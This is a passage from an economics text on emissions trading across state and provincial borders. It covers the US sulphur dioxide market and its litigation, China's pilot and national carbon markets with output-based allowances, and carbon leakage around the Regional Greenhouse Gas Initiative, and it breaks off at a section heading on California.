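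In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) examined the choices of coal and scrubbers that owners had made for 761 coal-fired units by 2002. They used these choices to estimate the cost of each option, then predicted what the owners would have chosen under a uniform standard that gave the same total emissions.

| Estimate | What trade is compared with | Saving per year, in 1995 dollars |
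|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast for Phase I | Uniform standard | $250 million |
| Ellerman's team, forecast for Phase I | Uniform standard | $360 million |
| Carlson and colleagues, actual costs in 1995 and 1996 | Uniform standard | Slightly below zero |
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast for Phase II | Uniform standard of 1.2 pounds | $784 million |
| Ellerman's team, forecast for Phase II | Uniform standard | $1.92 billion |
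| Chan and colleagues, choices observed in 2002 | Uniform standard loose enough to match actual emissions | $200 million |

The $200 million saving was about 20% of what the 761 units spent on compliance. The saving was only a quarter of the forecast by Carlson and colleagues, partly because the two estimates compare trading with different uniform standards. In 2002 the units emitted about 7 million tons, 40% more than their allowances for that year, because they had bought extra allowances or saved them from earlier years. A uniform standard that allowed 7 million tons would have been fairly easy to meet, so the saving from trading was smaller.

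Some owners also passed up savings. Chan and colleagues found that 14 of the units installed scrubbers after 1995, at a cost of between $247 and $1,702 for each ton removed, when an allowance cost about $160. Those scrubbers added about $88 million to costs in 2002. But a single-year estimate leaves out what plants gained by saving allowances for later, so Chan and colleagues treat $200 million as a lower bound.

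None of these figures measures the cost of closing state borders. A uniform standard rules out all trade, whereas separate state markets would still let plants within a state trade with each other. The standard in Chan and colleagues' comparison also lets the 761 units emit as much as they did after buying allowances from other plants, many of them in other states. Closed borders would have prevented those out-of-state purchases.

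### Where the pollution went

In the decade after the law passed, researchers found that fine sulphate particles, which form in the air from sulphur dioxide, were killing many people. Schmalensee and Stavins collect estimates that put the program's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from better health. The harm from a ton of sulphur dioxide therefore depends mainly on how many people live downwind.

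Chan and colleagues used a model that follows each plant's emissions to the counties where people breathe them, and valued each death at $6 million in 2000 dollars. Across the 761 units, health damage was $170 million lower under trade than under the uniform standard. The difference was only 0.18% because most of the pollution reached densely populated areas in both cases.

They then compared actual emissions with what each unit in the program would have emitted under a ban on trade, using only its own allowances for the year and any it had saved. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons either way. With trade, the damage was $2.1 billion higher, or 1.8%, and about 386 more people died that year. Plants west of the Mississippi, which were close to low-sulphur coal and far from large cities, had cut emissions cheaply and sold their spare allowances to plants in the Midwest and East.

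Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million and concluding that trade did more harm than good, because the two figures cover different plants and are measured against different alternatives. They did not estimate what a ban on trade would have cost.

The 761 units used purchased allowances to cover about 1.3 million tons of their emissions. By a rough calculation, the extra damage comes to about $1,600 for each of those tons, or about $600 if each death is valued at $2 million. Trade was worthwhile in 2002 only if it saved more than that per ton moved, on average. This seems doubtful with allowances at $160, though the last cuts under a ban might have been very expensive.

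Schmalensee and Stavins report that the market created no significant "hot spots", meaning places with unacceptably high pollution. This is consistent with the extra deaths, because a small increase in risk across a large population still causes deaths. In most of the counties where trade raised the damage, it did so by only 1% to 5%.

### When a border pays for itself

Suppose a plant in the rural West can cut a ton of sulphur dioxide for $200, and a plant near an eastern city can cut one for $500. If the eastern plant buys an allowance from the western one, the western plant cuts one ton more and the eastern plant one ton less, which saves $300. But a ton from the western plant does $1,000 of harm, while a ton from the eastern plant does $4,000. The trade therefore adds $3,000 of harm to save $300, a net loss of $2,700. Both firms still profit, because neither pays for the harm.

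Write c for the cost of cutting one more ton and h for the harm a ton does. When a seller's allowance lets a buyer emit one more ton,

net gain = (c of buyer − c of seller) − (h of buyer − h of seller).

If harm is the same everywhere, the second bracket is zero, and a border that stops the trade only adds cost. If harm depends on place, stopping trades like the one above can prevent enough harm to outweigh that cost. The same would hold for any other capped activity, including AI training, if its harm depended on where it took place.

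However, a border also blocks good trades. If the eastern plant could cut emissions more cheaply, selling permits to the West would save money and move pollution away from people. A border helps most when the cost of cutting emissions and the harm they cause are high in the same places. Chan and colleagues found this pattern for sulphur dioxide, with both rising from west to east.

A trading ratio deals with the harm more directly. Because a ton from the eastern plant does four times as much harm, the regulator could require that plant to hand over four western allowances for each ton it emits. Four allowances would cost at least $800, so the plant would make its own cut for $500. The ratio also makes a trade in the opposite direction profitable. If the eastern plant cuts an extra ton for $500, the western plant can emit four more tons and save $800. Harm stays the same and total costs fall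 by $300, but emissions rise by three tons. A regulator that adopts damage-based ratios therefore can't keep a fixed cap on tons.

### New York's penalty on sales upwind

Wind carries sulphur dioxide from 14 states, as far away as Wisconsin and Tennessee, to New York's Adirondack mountains, where the thin soil does little to neutralise acid. In 1999 Governor George Pataki ordered New York's generators to cut their emissions by 2007 to half of what federal law allowed. But under a national cap, extra cuts in New York free allowances, which a plant in Ohio could buy and use to emit more sulphur dioxide upwind of the Adirondacks.

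New York passed a law in 2000 to keep sulphur dioxide allowances sold by its companies from being used in 14 upwind states. If an allowance reached one of those states, even through a later resale, New York took everything the company had received for it. A company could avoid the penalty only by attaching a condition to the allowance that barred its use in those states.

The penalty had a small effect on prices. In the first ruling on the law, *Clean Air Markets Group v. Pataki*, Hurd (2002) found that New York allowances sold for 2.5% to 5% less than others. This discount cost one owner, NRG Energy, about half a million dollars on 70,000 allowances worth $11.9 million.

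The small discount suggests that the law could not have done much for the Adirondacks. Plants in 33 other states could still use New York's allowances and sell their own unrestricted ones to the upwind states. New York was also a minor supplier, as its units accounted for 2.65% of the original Phase I cap, compared with 72.1% for units in the upwind states. When only one small seller restricts its sales, buyers can get allowances from others and continue polluting in the same places.

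Power companies, brokers and mining firms sued. Judge David Hurd blocked the law in April 2002, and the appeals court upheld his decision in August 2003. The appeals judges reasoned that taking all the proceeds amounted to a ban on the sales, and that Congress had chosen a national market to reduce costs. New York shared Congress's aim of reducing acid rain, but the law still failed because it interfered with the method Congress had chosen. New York could set stricter limits for its own plants but could not use allowance sales to control emissions in other states. Hurd also found that the law unconstitutionally obstructed commerce between states, a question the appeals court left open.

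### A budget for each state

By the early 2000s the health evidence justified much deeper cuts, but the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to lower the national cap. The agency tried to get around this limit in 2005 with the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which required plants in much of the eastern United States to hand over up to about three allowances for each ton they emitted. The rule gave each state an emissions budget, but as the law firm Hunton explains, a state's plants could exceed it by buying allowances from other states.

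North Carolina and others challenged the rule. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent its own emissions from interfering with air quality in another, and North Carolina argued that unlimited trade let its neighbours avoid that duty by buying allowances. In July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. According to ELR's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the judges found regional caps "fundamentally flawed" when the EPA had not measured each state's contribution. WilmerHale's *The DC Circuit Doesn't Care for CAIR* reports that they also held that the agency had no authority to cancel or limit the allowances Congress had created, so it could not demand three allowances for each ton. In December the court let the rule stay in force until the EPA replaced it.

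In 2011, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule replaced the earlier rule. It issued new allowances and divided the states into two trading zones for sulphur dioxide. Each state again had a budget, but the rule now limited how far its plants could exceed it by buying allowances. Together, they could exceed the budget by a set margin, since a hot summer or a breakdown at a nuclear plant can raise coal use for a year. Beyond that margin, plants had to surrender extra allowances.

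If a state has a budget of 100,000 tons, a margin of 18% and an extra duty of two allowances for each ton beyond the margin, its plants can emit 118,000 tons at one allowance each. If they emit 120,000 tons, the last 2,000 need three allowances each, for a total of 124,000. At an allowance price of $100, a plant pays $100 for a ton inside the margin and $300 for a ton beyond it. Trade across the state line therefore carries no surcharge until the state's emissions exceed the margin, and then a surcharge of $200 per ton. Unlike a border tax, the surcharge raises no revenue, because plants surrender extra allowances, each of which could have covered another ton.

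The price of the original national allowances rose and fell with these events. Schmalensee and Stavins give the figures from 2004 onwards:

| Date | Price per ton | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About $160 | National trade under the 1990 law |
| 2004 auction | $273 | Firms expect a tighter cap |
| 2005 auction | $703 | The EPA prepares the Clean Air Interstate Rule |
| Peak in 2005 | Over $1,200 | Hurricanes and rail failures disrupt supplies of gas and low-sulphur coal |
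| Day of the July 2008 ruling | From $315 to $115 | The court rejects unlimited trade between states |
| 2009 auction | $70 | The EPA works on a replacement |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 | State budgets are in prospect |

Allowances sold for 56 cents because hardly anyone needed them, not because cutting sulphur had become almost free. Plants had to make cuts to satisfy other rules, and by 2010 they were emitting 5.1 million tons under a national cap of 8.95 million. The losses fell on holders of saved allowances, including firms that had cut early because they expected a stricter program to accept those allowances.

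Schmalensee and Stavins call the 2011 rule the market's "death-knell" because it greatly reduced the scope for trade between states. The rule does seem to have ended the market, but most of the fall in price came earlier. The price was down to $70 before the EPA proposed the rule, although traders knew after the 2008 decision that unlimited trade would not return. Schmalensee and Stavins add that the market's success may have made plants' costs more alike, which would have left less to gain from trade anyway.

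Judges suspended the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule at the end of 2011 and struck it down in August 2012, which disappointed allowance traders, according to *Ruling sets back US emissions trading*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2014, and the EPA then ran the program. The agency removed Texas from the sulphur dioxide market in 2017, as its *Cross-State Air Pollution Rule* records.

The sulphur dioxide budgets for the remaining states are still in place in 2026. The Cross-State Air Pollution Rule also covers ozone, and the current dispute is over the Good Neighbor Plan, which the EPA adopted in 2023 to address the 2015 ozone standard. The Supreme Court put that plan on hold in June 2024. Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks EPA's cross-state air pollution plan* (2024) reports that the majority faulted the EPA for not explaining whether its choice of cost-effective cuts would still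 make sense if some states dropped out. Harvard EELP's *Air Transport Rules* lists the plan as due for rollback. The EPA announced the first phase of the rollback on 30 January 2026, with proposals that would settle eight states' obligations under the 2015 standard.

### State lines or damage ratios

State budgets limit the kind of trade that caused the damage in 2002, when plants in Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia bought many allowances from elsewhere. But state lines are a crude guide to harm. A plant in a remote corner of Pennsylvania can still sell allowances to one just upwind of Philadelphia, even if that puts many more people at risk. The budgets also restrict trade between two plants on opposite banks of the Ohio River, even though their smoke reaches much the same people.

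A single border through the middle of the country might have done better. Chan and colleagues' map of the effects of trade shows a sharp divide from western Indiana down to the Gulf Coast, with more damage to the east and less to the west. A border near that line would have stopped many of the most harmful trades while still letting eastern plants trade with one another. The bills that Congress dropped in 1990 would have created a market roughly like this, though they were meant to address acid rain, so their border might have been elsewhere.

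Damage-based ratios would be even more precise, and in support of them both Chan and colleagues and Schmalensee and Stavins cite work by Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn. Nobody knows exactly how much harm each plant does. Chan and colleagues' estimate of the extra damage from trade ranges from $750 million to $3.4 billion, depending on how deadly the particles are and how much a life is worth, but it stays between 1.4% and 1.8% of total damage. A ratio depends only on how harmful one plant is compared with another, so much of this uncertainty cancels out, although errors about wind and population would not.

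Deciding which harm to count is harder. Had Congress set trading ratios in 1990, it would probably have based them on damage to lakes and forests, and a plant whose smoke missed the Adirondacks but reached a large city might have got a favourable ratio. The EPA would have needed to revise the ratios as the health evidence came in, and each revision would have changed the value of allowances that firms already held. After the 2008 ruling, the EPA could not have made such revisions to the national allowances without a new law. The Clean Air Act already made each state responsible for its own emissions, so state budgets were legally easier, even though pollution crosses state lines.

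## China: from provincial pilots to a national market

Unlike the American sulphur dioxide market, China's carbon market began locally. From 2013 the government had a handful of cities and provinces run their own markets, and in 2021 it opened a national one, where a power plant can buy allowances from a plant in any province. The national market still has no fixed cap because the number of allowances grows with firms' output, and this design has its own economic cost.

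### Eight local markets

The central government announced the pilots in 2011. Shenzhen's opened in June 2013, and Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangdong, Hubei and Chongqing followed. These seven covered more than 2,000 companies, according to the study *Carbon price volatility*. Fujian later added an eighth. A firm in one local market could not use allowances from another.

Each local government wrote its own rules. Beijing included universities, hospitals and public transport, as *Can China's Carbon Emissions Trading System Achieve the Synergistic Effect* notes, and Hubei held back 8% of its allowances as a reserve. Most pilots listed the industries they covered, but Hubei covered all industrial firms above a certain size. Its market has about 500 participants, including some data centres, according to *Compare ETS*, a survey by ICAP, an international partnership of governments with carbon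 markets. Hubei gives away most of its allowances, some in proportion to a firm's past emissions and some by a benchmark, a standard quantity of emissions per unit of output. Before linking their markets, two governments would have had to decide whether an allowance from a generous system should count in full in a strict one.

Prices still differ widely. The Yicai Research Institute's *Carbon market monthly report* (2026) has the figures for October 2026, from which the averages for Tianjin, Fujian and Chongqing follow by dividing turnover by volume:

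| Market | Average price, yuan per tonne | Tonnes traded in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 100 | 316,000 |
| Shanghai | 57 | 220,000 |
| Shenzhen | 45 | 52,000 |
| Chongqing | 39 | 36,000 |
| Guangdong | 38 | 15,000 |
| Hubei | 36 | 71,000 |
| Tianjin | 31 | 182,000 |
| Fujian | 16 | 46,000 |
| National market | 95 | 52,345,000 |

A hundred yuan is about $15. If a Beijing firm could have bought permits in Fujian, it would have saved about 84 yuan on the first tonne.

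Putting these gaps straight into the formula for the gains from trade would be a mistake, because the formula assumes that the price equals the cost of the last unit cut. That is plausible only if firms trade enough. Xinhua's *Guangdong carbon market remains unchanged* (2026) reports that the whole Guangdong market traded 21 tonnes on 28 September 2026, for less than 800 yuan. A price based on so little trade is weak evidence of what it would cost Guangdong's firms to cut their next million tonnes. The largest emitters have also moved to the national market, so the table now compares the pilot markets without them.

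### Provincial targets with and without trade

A separate policy gives a better estimate of the cost of confining emissions cuts within provincial borders. The Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 required a 17% cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP, which the central government divided into binding provincial targets through political negotiation. Richer coastal provinces generally had to cut more, and no province could pay another to cut on its behalf.

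*Quantifying regional economic impacts of CO2 intensity targets in China* (Zhang, Rausch and colleagues, 2013) simulates China's provincial CO2 intensity targets in a model of 30 provincial economies that trade goods with each other and with the rest of the world. It then replaces the provincial targets with a single national target that achieves the same cut in intensity and lets allowances move between provinces.

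| | Separate provincial targets | National target with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Carbon price, yuan per tonne | 119 to 450 | 235 |
| Loss to China's households | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| The same, if workers can move freely between provinces | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Loss to households in Shanxi | about 11% | about 10% |

The losses are in household consumption and exclude any benefit from cleaner air or a cooler climate. Trading allowances reduces the national loss by about a fifth. The reduction is smaller when workers can move freely, at least in these rounded figures, presumably because people can leave the provinces where the targets hurt most, which partly substitutes for trading.

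The cheapest cuts were often in provinces with easy targets. Qinghai, in the west, had to cut its intensity by only 10% and could have cut coal use much further at low cost, while Beijing and Jiangsu, which already had efficient industry, faced hard targets and high prices. Under the national target, Ningxia and Guizhou, two poor and very carbon-intensive provinces, make far deeper cuts and sell the allowances. Both gain a lot in percentage terms, but their economies are small, so this adds little to the national total.

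Shanxi also depends on coal, but it loses a tenth of its consumption with or without trade because it mines coal for the rest of the country. When national coal use falls by around 25%, its main export shrinks, largely regardless of whether the targets are provincial or national. Shanxi also has a hard target of its own, and trade lets it cut less, but this reduces its loss by only about one percentage point. A poor coal province therefore tends to gain from trade if it burns coal wastefully and can stop cheaply, and to lose from the policy as a whole if it relies on selling coal to others.

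The columns differ both in whether provinces can trade and in how allowances are divided. In the national scenario, Zhang and colleagues share out the value of the allowances in proportion to each province's original emissions, rather than giving each province the allowances its negotiated target implied and then letting it trade. This favours carbon-intensive places such as Ningxia and removes the extra burden that negotiators had put on the coast. The national saving comes from letting cuts happen where they are cheapest. The gains and losses of individual provinces come partly from trade and partly from the new division of allowances, which a government could choose to change.

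Springmann, Zhang and Karplus (2016), in *Consumption-Based Adjustment of Emissions-Intensity Targets*, consider only how to divide the target among provinces. If a western province makes steel for buildings on the coast, an ordinary target counts the emissions against the west, whereas a consumption-based target counts them against the coast. This may well be fairer, but without trade, a stricter target for the coast also moves the cuts there, where Zhang and colleagues find them expensive. With trade, the government could give the coast fewer allowances and leave the cuts in the west.

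Zhang and colleagues compared two equilibria of the 2007 economy without modelling growth, so they caution against treating the results as a forecast. They first assumed that electricity prices rise with the cost of carbon, but the Chinese government held many of these prices down. When they added these price controls to the provincial targets, the loss rose from 1.5% to 1.6%, because customers had less reason to save power. The model also omits the practical problem of who would be responsible for meeting a national target, which was less clear than for provincial targets, where provincial governments were responsible.

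### The national market

When the national market opened in July 2021, it covered only power stations, a little over 2,100 coal and gas plants that produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide. In March 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium smelting. By September 2026 the market covered 3,680 large emitters with combined emissions of about 8.3 billion tonnes, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). Chemicals and petrochemicals are next, starting with ammonia, oil refining, methanol and ethylene. China Economic Review's *China to add chemicals, petrochemicals to carbon emissions offsetting scheme* (2026) reports that this would bring coverage to about 80% of national emissions and complete a plan to include every major industrial emitter by 2027.

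Allowances averaged 62 yuan in 2025, according to the Greek news site sofokleous10.gr (2026), and closed at 98 yuan on 20 October 2026, about double their price when the market launched. Trade is growing, but firms traded only 235 million tonnes in 2025, roughly 3% of the emissions covered. Much of the trading happens shortly before firms have to hand in their allowances. Firms that receive about as many allowances as they need have little reason to trade, so a low volume doesn't prove that the market is failing.

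Newspim's *China's emission allowance trading passes 1 billion tonnes* (2026) reports the environment ministry's estimate, given at a press conference, that the market saved 56.8 billion yuan over 2021–2025. Like the American sulphur estimates, this figure depends on what the ministry assumes firms would otherwise have had to do. It can't be read as the gain from opening provincial borders.

### Allowances that grow with output

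In China's national market, the government has set a benchmark for each type of plant and has given each plant allowances equal to that benchmark multiplied by its actual output. Economists call this a tradable performance standard. The total number of allowances is the sum of these allocations, whereas in the markets described so far the government fixes the total first and then divides it.

Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, an allowance costs 95 yuan, and two plants each generate 1,000 megawatt-hours.

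| | Cleaner plant | Dirtier plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per megawatt-hour | 0.7 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |
| Total emissions | 700 | 900 |
| Allowances received | 800 | 800 |
| Trade | sells 100 | buys 100 |
| Carbon cost of one more megawatt-hour, if the allocation is fixed | 66.5 yuan | 85.5 yuan |
| The same, if the allocation grows with output | −9.5 yuan | 9.5 yuan |

With a fixed allocation, the dirtier plant pays for all 0.9 tonnes when it generates another megawatt-hour. Under the Chinese rule it also receives 0.8 of an allowance for having generated the power, so it pays for only 0.1 tonnes. The cleaner plant receives more than it uses and makes a profit on the allowances each time it expands. If p is the allowance price, e the plant's emissions per unit and b the benchmark,

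carbon cost of one more unit = p × e − p × b.

The first term is the ordinary charge for emitting. The second is a subsidy for producing, worth 76 yuan per megawatt-hour in the example. The ministry's 2026 report presents this as a merit. In the words of SMM's *Ministry of Ecology and Environment Releases National Carbon Market Development Report*, the market encourages firms with advanced low-carbon technology "to produce more".

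Under this rule, a plant that lowers its emissions by a tonne while producing the same amount of electricity still gains 95 yuan. But the subsidy keeps electricity cheap, which removes most of the incentive for customers to use less of it. To reach the same total emissions, the government has to set tighter benchmarks and push plants into more expensive technical cuts. Montgomery's theorem does not apply, because a plant's allocation depends on its output. The total is also uncertain. If both plants generate 10% more, they receive 1,760 allowances instead of 1,600.

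Goulder, Long and colleagues (2019) simulated the rule for the power sector in *China's Unconventional Nationwide CO₂ Emissions Trading System*, a working paper whose journal version appeared at the end of 2021. In their central case, the rule costs about 47% more than cap and trade, partly because of the output subsidy and partly because the government uses several benchmarks, which limits the savings from trade.

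If the same two plants have separate benchmarks, 0.72 for the cleaner one and 0.88 for the dirtier one, the total is still 1,600 allowances, but only 20 change hands instead of 100, and the dirtier plant pays 1,900 yuan instead of 9,500. A province full of old plants would much prefer this, and Goulder and colleagues count it as a distributional advantage of the system. However, moving a megawatt-hour from the dirtier plant to the cleaner one avoids 0.2 tonnes of emissions, worth 19 yuan, and the two owners together gain only 3.8 yuan from the move, compared with the full 19 under a single benchmark. Separate benchmarks therefore do some of the same harm as barring trade between provinces, even though allowances can still be traded freely. They protect the provinces where cuts would otherwise happen, so the cuts happen where they are more expensive. A fixed cap with more free allowances for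 those provinces would avoid this.

Leakage and existing taxes also affect the comparison behind the 47%. The Chinese rule raises electricity prices less than cap and trade does, so it causes less leakage to other countries. *China's New Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System* (Goulder, Long and colleagues, 2024) models the whole economy and finds that interactions with the tax system substantially affect the comparison with cap and trade. Higher consumer prices reduce what wages can buy, which discourages work on top of the effect of existing taxes, and the Chinese rule adds less to this effect because it keeps electricity cheaper. The paper also finds that the system's environmental benefits are well above its costs. The relevant alternative in 2021 may have been no national market, since officials in a fast-growing economy were wary of fixing total emissions in advance.

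AFPBB News' *First State Council document on China's carbon market* (2026) reports that Xia Yingxian, who heads the ministry's climate department, said that by 2027 industries with fairly stable emissions would have a total number of allowances set in advance, which the government would distribute to firms. The ministry repeated in October 2026 that stable industries would go first and that firms would gradually have to pay for more of their allowances. These are still plans, and a fixed total would not by itself end the subsidy. If the government divided the total according to current output, a plant that generated one more megawatt-hour would still receive nearly a full benchmark's worth of allowances, and most of them would come out of the shares of the thousands of other firms. The subsidy ends only when the government sells the allowances or ties free ones to something the firm can no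 longer change, such as its output in a past year.

### What regulated firms did

The best firm-level evidence indicates that the pilots reduced emissions. *The effectiveness of China's regional carbon market pilots in reducing firm emissions* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records from 2009 to 2015 to compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones before and after the markets opened. Regulated firms cut their emissions by 16.7% and their emissions intensity by 9.7%, by saving energy and switching to cleaner fuels. They employed fewer people and used less capital, but their productivity improved.

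If the intensity figure is per unit of output, the two numbers imply that output fell by about 8%, but Cui and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on output overall. The cuts were larger in pilots with higher prices, more active trading and allocations based on total emissions instead of intensity. The algebra above predicts larger cuts when allocations are based on total emissions, but the pilots differed in too many other ways for the difference to be attributed to the allocation rule alone.

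*Has China's Pilot Emissions Trading Scheme Influenced the Carbon Intensity of Output?* is less encouraging. It looks at six pilots as whole regions and finds a significant fall in intensity only in Beijing and Guangdong. A real effect on the regulated firms could easily be hard to see in a whole region's figures, and it could disappear from them if other firms took over the production. However, *Evaluating regional carbon emissions trading in China* finds no such leakage in the four pilots it studies.

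An earlier Chinese programme shows how much a regulator can miss by watching only the firms it regulates. In 2006 the government picked the 1,008 industrial firms that used the most energy, which together accounted for 47% of industrial energy use, and in practice gave each one an energy quota that it could not trade. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses business registers to find companies with the same owners as these firms. The regulated firms cut their energy use by about 16%, but they did so by producing about 20% less, with no measurable gain in efficiency. Unregulated affiliates in the same narrow line of business raised their output by about 12%, which offset 40% of the lost output because the affiliates were smaller. Affiliates in other industries did not grow, which supports the view that the groups were moving production and not simply expanding.

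Unrelated competitors grew too. Allowing for both kinds of shift, Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme cut aggregate energy use by 4%, and that its benefits exceeded its costs only if avoiding a ton of carbon emissions is worth more than $161. They cite values of $51 to $125 for the climate damage from a ton, and local health benefits add at most $17. Under other assumptions the threshold could be as low as $114, so the programme's benefits may have exceeded its costs. Official assessments had judged the programme a success based on the regulated firms' own energy use, and the government then extended it to some 16,000 firms.

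A permit market would similarly encourage a group to move production to an affiliate outside the market, but how strongly depends on the allocation rule. With a fixed allocation, the dirtier plant in the example would free 85.5 yuan of allowances for every megawatt-hour it shifted. Under the Chinese rule, it would also lose the allowances it received for generating that power, so it would gain only 9.5 yuan, and the cleaner plant would lose money by shifting production. The output subsidy therefore discourages evasion, although it also makes the national market more expensive.

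For quotas, Chen and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of setting one limit for the whole group, using public ownership records. The group would then have no reason to move work to a less suitable factory just to escape the rule. In their model, this saves 10% more energy at the same cost to the economy.

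## The north-eastern states and California: leakage across an uncapped border

The United States has no national cap on carbon dioxide, so some states have created their own markets. Eleven eastern states run the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which covers power plants, and California runs a market that covers about 85% of its emissions. Both share electricity grids with states where power plants need no allowances. In the example of A and B, closing the border raised the cost of a fixed total cut. When the neighbour has no cap, the total cut is no longer fixed, because electricity and goods can cross a border that is closed to allowances.

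### How a cut reappears outside the border

Imported power is the fastest channel of leakage. Grid operators call on the cheapest plants first, so if an allowance adds a few dollars to the cost of running a plant in New York, a plant in Pennsylvania may run in its place within the hour. Manufacturers lose market share more slowly, as customers find suppliers that pay no carbon cost. California's market had this effect on some suppliers, especially those whose products competitors could easily match. Over several years, companies may also put new investment outside the cap. Finally, if capped plants burn less coal and gas, both fuels become cheaper and buyers elsewhere burn more of them. This channel operates without trade in electricity or goods, but it is weak when the capped region is small.

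Suppose that a cut inside the border costs $20 a ton and 40% of it reappears outside. Each ton cut then lowers total emissions by only 0.6 tons, so the cost per net ton is $20 / 0.6, or about $33. In general,

cost per net ton = cost per ton cut inside / (1 − leakage rate).

A cut that costs $20 per ton within the capped area costs $40 per net ton at 50% leakage and $200 at 90%. Above 100% leakage, the cut raises total emissions, however much is spent.

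Leakage can exceed 100% when the neighbour's plants are dirtier. Suppose a gas plant inside the cap can make a megawatt-hour for $30 and emits 0.4 tons, while a coal plant across the border can make one for $35 and emits 1 ton. At an allowance price of $20 a ton, the gas plant's cost rises to $38 and the coal plant runs instead. The capped region records a cut of 0.4 tons, but emissions outside rise by 1 ton, so leakage is 250%. In a simulation of the mid-Atlantic grid with RGGI allowances at $20, coal plants replaced efficient gas plants in this way, and total emissions rose by 2.9 million short tons in a year.

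If a gas plant outside the cap replaces one megawatt-hour from a coal plant inside it, emissions fall by 1 ton inside the cap and rise by 0.4 tons outside. Leakage is 40%, even though all of the production has moved. The leakage rate therefore depends on what the neighbours burn as well as on how much production they take over.

Leakage could be negative if demand from the capped states led developers to build wind and solar farms in neighbouring states. Stump (2025), in *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage*, looked for this effect in the states bordering RGGI. Solar generation there rose by 226% relative to states further away, but none of the bordering states had a commercial solar plant before 2007, so Stump gives the figure little weight.

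### RGGI and its neighbours

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) began in 2009 with ten states in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic. It covers power plants of at least 25 megawatts, whose owners buy most of their allowances at quarterly auctions. Power from plants outside the member states requires no allowances.

At first the north-eastern states' cap was too loose to have much effect. New York's grid operator examined emissions and power flows from 2008 to September 2010 and found that allowance costs had no statistically significant effect on either, Power Magazine reported. The operator concluded that allowance prices were too low to cause much leakage. In 2014 the states lowered the cap from 165 million allowances to 91 million.

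The best-known estimate comes from Fell and Maniloff's *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (2018). They used detailed generation and transmission data to track how heavily each plant ran before and after the market opened. They compared plants in three groups of states: RGGI members; Pennsylvania and Ohio, which had good transmission lines into the region; and states too far away for RGGI to affect them. The distant plants show what would probably have happened without the cap, provided that no other changes affected the three groups differently.

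*Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an earlier presentation of the work, reported changes in capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power. Capacity factor fell by 10 percentage points at coal plants in RGGI states, and rose by 12 points at efficient gas plants in Pennsylvania and 6 points at those in Ohio. Transmission data also showed more power flowing from those two states into the capped region.

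According to Stump's summary of the published study, emissions in the RGGI states fell by 8.8 million tons and emissions in Pennsylvania and Ohio rose by 4.5 million. The net cut was therefore 4.3 million tons and the leakage rate was 51%, which roughly doubles the cost of each net ton. The 2015 version of the study put leakage at a quarter to a third, so the estimate is sensitive to the method.

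A leakage rate of about half is consistent with gas plants across the border replacing nearly all of the lost coal power, since gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same energy. Fell and Maniloff found no matching switch from coal to gas inside the RGGI states. The net cut may therefore have come mostly from spare capacity at cleaner plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio. A region surrounded by coal plants could have lost the same amount of production without reducing total emissions.

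Shale gas is the main reason to doubt Fell and Maniloff's estimate. Gas became very cheap in the same years, and Pennsylvania and Ohio sit on large deposits, so their gas plants might have run more even without RGGI. Fell and Maniloff control for fuel prices, but a regional price may not capture everything that changed for a plant close to the wells. In another statistical study, Zhou and Huang estimated RGGI's leakage at 43% to 85%, so Fell and Maniloff's estimate is at least not an outlier.

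Bringing Pennsylvania under the cap would have closed the largest gap. In 2019, when allowances cost $5.20, Governor Tom Wolf ordered his administration to join RGGI. Resources for the Future's *The Prospects for Pennsylvania as a RGGI Member* projected that membership would reduce coal generation in the state and raise its retail electricity prices in 2030 by about 1% if the cap fell by 3% a year.

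Pennsylvania's RGGI rule was ready in April 2022 but never took effect. A court ruled in 2023 that it was an unlawful tax, and Democrats later gave it up to get a state budget passed (Hanna, *Pennsylvania Withdraws From RGGI*, 2026). RealClearInvestigations' *Power On* (2026) dates the budget deal to November 2025 and the end of the court case to 6 January 2026.

Opponents of RGGI in Pennsylvania argued that merely planning to join had driven investment away. RealClearInvestigations reports that a Pittsburgh boilermakers' union lost about 30% of its members between 2019 and 2024, and that its members worked more hours on fossil-fuel plants in Ohio and West Virginia than in all of Pennsylvania. Investors could have reacted to a cap they expected, but the figures include no comparison with what would have happened without the plan, so they can't show how much of the loss it caused.

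Virginia was a member of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) from 2021 to 2023, left under Governor Glenn Youngkin, and resumed its obligations on 1 July 2026 under a law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in February, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Virginia Rejoins RGGI* (2026). Hausman (2026), in *Virginia to rejoin the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, counts ten other members.

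WVTF's *Virginia is back in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2026) reports that emissions from the state's power plants fell by 22% during its first membership and rose again after it left. This does not prove that the market works, as supporters claim, because leakage would produce the same pattern. While Virginia was a member, its plants would run less and its customers would buy more electricity from West Virginia and Pennsylvania. Distinguishing a real cut from a transfer requires counting emissions in neighbouring states too.

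Virginians pay for the allowances either way. The auctions raised $827 million in three years, and the state spent half of it on energy efficiency, including insulation for poorer households. This time the main utility, Dominion, has proposed higher fees to cover its allowances, and lawmakers have approved rebates.

### California's charge on imported power

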